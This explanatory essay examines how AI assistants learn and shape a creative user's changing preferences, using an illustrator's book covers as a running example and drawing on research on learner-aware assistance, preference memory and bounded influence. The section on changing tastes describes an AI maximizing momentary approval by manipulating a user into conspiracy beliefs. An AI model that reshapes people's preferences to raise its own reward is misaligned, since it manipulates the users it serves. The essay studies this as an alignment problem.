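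If the person already knows the best machine and only occasionally asks for the wrong one, the assistant can play whichever machine the person has requested most often. But this rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose the illustrator tries cut paper once, the glue smears, and she goes back to flat colour. An assistant that counts her requests will keep supplying flat covers, so she never finds out that the smear was bad luck. Chan and colleagues prove that a person who always asks for whatever has worked best so far can get stuck with the worse option in this way.

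One remedy is for the assistant to try every option again at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise choose the option the person requests most often. As long as the person most often requests the option with the best record so far, the share of rounds spent on worse options shrinks towards zero.

The researchers also trained assistants to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four machines. One kind of simulated person asked for the machine that had paid best so far, except for 10% of the time, when they asked for a random one. An assistant trained for this learner raised the total payout by 2.13, while one trained for a person who already knew the best machine lowered it by 3.95. For four of the five learning strategies, treating a learner as someone with settled preferences was worse than giving no help.

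The people who were easiest to help weren't always the best learners. Someone who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss does fairly badly alone, but each request shows the assistant whether the previous round was a win or a loss, so the assistant can do the learning. With help, this strategy had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. By the same reasoning, a quick "yes, more" or "no" after each draft could be more useful to the illustrator's assistant than a careful choice at the end of the week.

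In another version, the assistant could either choose the machine itself or let the person choose. The trained assistant first tried all the machines so that the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose and used what it had seen. This would be a sensible way to spend the early part of a commission. But the payout rates never changed, so nobody got bored or developed a new standard. All the machines were also available from the start, and this strategy would not help an assistant return to cut paper if cut paper were not already on its list.

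### Learning from the examples she explores

Generated examples can help when a person can't describe what she wants. In the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, a person ranks a batch of generated options, and the algorithm makes the next batch resemble the top-ranked ones. If the illustrator sees covers with texture levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and ranks the last two highest, the next batch might centre on 7. Robotics researchers have used the method to fit exoskeletons and other machines to individual people. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that work on learning preferences from rankings has mostly aimed for an accurate final result, and also examines how people perceive the process of teaching a robot. The process matters in creative work because someone who has to rank forty nearly identical covers may give up before the method finds anything.

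What people choose to examine is also evidence of their preferences. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses the behaviours that people select for a closer look while customising a robot. Someone who selects a behaviour has judged it roughly right but has not decided to keep it. The method learns from these selections which features people care about, because features designed by engineers can leave out something important.

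An assistant that described covers only by colour and lettering would have no way to describe cast shadows. If the illustrator kept enlarging photographs of pop-up books, the assistant might learn that depth was worth describing, even though she had never chosen a cover for its depth. It should still be careful about concluding that she likes depth, because people also enlarge things that puzzle or annoy them.

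### When help changes the taste

Working with paper may show the illustrator what she liked all along, or it may change what she likes. If it changes her taste, it is not obvious which of her verdicts the assistant should try to satisfy. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem with a model in which an AI's actions can change how a person scores outcomes.

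In one example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 at first, and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. Over any period longer than two rounds, an AI that tries to maximize the sum of his scores, as he gives them at the time, does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, many people would call it education if Bob were a composer and the AI played him atonal music until he loved it.

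They compare eight goals that a designer might give the AI:

| What the AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Her verdict at each moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Her verdict at the end | Any influence is allowed if she finally approves |
| Her verdict at the start | It can lock in her old taste, and may still change her |
| The verdicts she would have reached without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
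| Her verdict at each moment, with no effect on how her taste develops | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Her immediate verdict only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan ahead |
| One verdict chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her taste |
| Every verdict she could come to hold, none of which may rate the AI as worse than no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

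Current recommenders that maximise clicks over time mostly optimise for the person's verdict at each moment. A reward model trained once on the illustrator's 200 choices would score options by her verdict at the start, so it would keep steering her towards flat colour after she had moved on to paper.

An assistant can change her even if its goal is based on her original wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his later self scores every round at −10.

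The last goal in the table is too strict for creative work, though it looks safest because it allows the assistant to do only what no possible version of the illustrator would regret. If one of the tastes she might develop excludes cut paper, she would score the draft at −2 with that taste. The rule would then forbid the assistant to show it, however much her other possible selves would gain, even though she could delete the draft in a second. Carroll and colleagues think there may be no neat solution, but they observe that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

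### Conditions for acceptable influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how. A system should aim for a person's well-being over time, subject to five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not cause lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject what happened when looking back on it.
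- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should protect the person's future options.

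Most of these are also formulas. For bounded influence, the total is

$$J_{\text{inf}} = \sum_{t} \Delta(t), \qquad \Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is what the system does, $\pi_0$ is the baseline and $d$ is a measure of distance. The total must stay within a budget, and each $\Delta(t)$ must stay below a separate limit.

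Suppose the assistant shows the illustrator cut-paper work for five weeks, and her liking for it rises from 4 out of 10 to 9. It would have stayed at 4 without the assistant, though a good art director would have raised it almost as much as the assistant did.

| Week | With the assistant | With no help | With an art director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
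| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

The assistant's influence is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 when measured against no help, but only 1 when measured against the art director. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on context, and suggest a human tutor as one for education. That seems fair for a maker who is learning a style, but it means the choice of baseline largely determines the result.

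The formula also scores lasting changes as worse than passing ones. If the illustrator still loves paper ten weeks later, the total measured against no help reaches 65. If she drops it after week 5 and returns to her old taste, the total stays at 15. Yet she would probably be happiest with a lasting new style. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each $\Delta(t)$ to control the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. A taste that moves away by 0.1 a week would eventually exceed any fixed limit, however gently the assistant had behaved.

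The other conditions give mixed results too. Learning a style often involves conflict, since a beginner's paper covers may look clumsy to someone who thinks of herself as a skilled illustrator. Under a strict reading of inner coherence, this conflict would count against the assistant. Reflective endorsement is easy to satisfy, because she would probably be glad of the change whether the assistant had taught her well or manipulated her.

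The conditions on facts and future options are the most useful here. An assistant that made up a claim that paper covers sell better would fail the condition on facts, and one that stopped showing her flat alternatives would fail the condition on future options. An assistant would meet both if it showed her good work in paper, warned her that the publisher's dull card might hide the shadows, and kept her flat draft ready to finish. Kanwal and Tran describe their formulas as a starting point and leave the limits and distance measures open. They report no test of the conditions on real users.

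### Keeping a tentative yes tentative

A reversible draft does little good if the assistant treats the first sign of interest as a decision. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026), in *How Systems Treat Intent*, reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They found that almost none of the systems distinguished what a user was considering from what the user had decided. If the illustrator typed "maybe try shadows", most of these systems would treat it the same as "use shadows".

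Ram and colleagues suggest that a system decide when to act based on how committed the person is to an idea. If the system is confident about what someone has in mind but the person is only toying with it, a preview is appropriate. If the person has firmly decided, the system may be justified in carrying the idea out. People could also mark part of a request as provisional. The illustrator, for example, could fix the size and title of a cover while leaving its material open.

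Their review also helps to match the four policies to what is missing from a request:

- She may not care about a detail, such as the file name of a draft. The assistant can choose one and let her change it.
- She may know what she wants without having said it. A question or a proposed interpretation will then help.
- She may have no answer yet, though she will accept some possibilities and reject others. The assistant should show her several.

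A question that is useful in one case can therefore be pointless in another. Most of the systems in the review used one method throughout, although a person's needs may change within an hour. Ram and colleagues worked from published descriptions of the systems, so they can show what designers have left out, but not how much users would gain if designers added it.

According to Fourati and colleagues, an assistant can switch from exploring to finishing the work automatically once the person's standard has hardly changed for several rounds and the person approves of both the standard and the result. Once the illustrator has settled on a torn front cover and said why she likes it, the assistant could prepare the print files without more questions. If her standard has stopped changing but she is still unhappy, Fourati and colleagues suggest finding out whether the problem is the standard, the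 draft or the way of working. More drafts would not help if she had come to dislike the standard itself.

Ram and colleagues also warn that people may come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. They found that systems seldom record who contributed what. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks which parts came from the person and which from the AI. A record like this would help the assistant as well as the illustrator. If the assistant suggested shadows on Monday and she asked for them on Thursday, it could check the record and treat her request as weaker evidence of an independent taste for shadows.

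### Memory that she can inspect and withdraw

An assistant that applies what it remembers too broadly can turn one experiment into a rule. Suppose the illustrator chose rough textures over smooth ones in 20 of 200 comparisons for crime novels, and in all ten comparisons for the poetry book. If the assistant pools these choices, it estimates that she prefers rough textures 14% of the time (30 of 210) and keeps offering smooth covers for the poetry book. If it uses only her choices for the poetry book, it has just ten to learn from, but all ten correctly favor rough textures. Keeping the projects separate also stops the assistant from applying to her next thriller a taste she may have developed only for the poems.

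*Designing with Cinematic Language* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few systems with a detailed answer to this problem. Before building it, the team interviewed ten people who make videos with AI, including six experienced practitioners. Participants wanted a system to notice their recurring choices, but also to let them see what it had learned, change or reject it, and control where it applied.

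The resulting tool, CineAssist, stores each preference together with the effect the person wanted and the kind of image involved. If someone chooses empty space over a centred figure to make a character look lonely, the tool doesn't record a general preference for empty space. A preference starts as "observed", becomes "tentative" if it recurs, and becomes "corroborated" if it keeps recurring in similar situations. Opposing choices make it "contradicted" and eventually "retired". Only corroborated preferences come up in a new task, and the person has to confirm each one before it affects the result.

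Six experts each made videos in five tasks, and He and colleagues then used six new images per person to test what the tool had learned. For each image, the expert compared a video made with the learned preferences and one made without them, not knowing which was which. The tool's preference-match accuracy was 77.8%, or 28 of 36 comparisons. One participant valued being able to decide whether to apply a preference, because each scene may have a different purpose.

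This is encouraging evidence that people can reuse confirmed preferences in new scenes. But the sample was only six people, and every preference concerned one of nine familiar film-making choices, such as lighting or camera angle. The experts were not breaking with their earlier work. CineAssist's memory also carries over between tasks, so the study doesn't show whether a memory limited to one project works better.

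Writing preferences down doesn't ensure that a model will extend them well either. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on conversations with 100 invented users. Each user had ten preferences that appeared in the conversations and three more that followed from them. Someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics, for example, might also want natural cleaning products. The models did worse as conversations grew longer and preferences became less explicit, and they also struggled to apply preferences to new situations. The newest models of late 2026 may do better, but an assistant that remembers "likes quiet covers" should still show the illustrator what it thinks that means for cut paper before relying on it.

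### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, models should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the time a question would take from the user. They should usually make an attempt and mention what further information would help. In creative work, they should prefer originality to polished cliché, but keep a user's deliberate stylistic choices unless the user wants an overhaul.

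In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview, and to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In one example, a user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want major changes to its content.

Under these principles, an assistant could show the illustrator a paper cover but shouldn't replace her flat one with it. The arithmetic for reversible drafts gives the same result. However, the principles only state what the companies want, and the assistant still has to judge whether the illustrator's flat colour is a deliberate choice or a habit she would be glad to lose.

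### The case against caution

Suppose the cover is worth 10 to the illustrator and each question she has to answer subtracts 1. If the assistant asks about the paper, the light, the lettering and eight other details, its questions subtract 11, more than the cover is worth. Some of her answers will also be guesses, which the assistant may then treat as firm instructions. It should ask only about things that would change what it does next, such as whether the publisher can print on bright card.

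An assistant that avoids disappointing her will also make timid proposals. Suppose a safe flat cover has a 90% chance of being worth 3 to her, a strange paper one has a 10% chance of being worth 50, and a draft she dislikes is worth −2. The safe draft is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5 on average, and the strange one 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2 = 3.2. The strange draft is the better one to show, even though she will probably dislike it. An assistant that judged itself by how often she approved would never offer it, and the record of her judgments would grow narrower.

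This argument weakens with repetition, because each failed experiment probably does more harm than the last. She might forgive the first one of the morning but close the program after the sixth. The estimate of 50 is also very uncertain for an option unlike anything she has judged, and an assistant could justify any odd picture by guessing too high.

Some makers want to be surprised, and asking them first can spoil the surprise. If the assistant asks whether the illustrator would like a title made of shadows, she can no longer come across it unprepared. She could instead give permission in advance, for example by asking for one draft in every batch that the assistant can't confidently score. The assistant could keep that draft out of her permanent record unless she chose to develop it, so she could enjoy a strange idea without getting more like it later. The permission would cover only drafts,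 because sending the surprise straight to the publisher would still put her at risk of losing 20.
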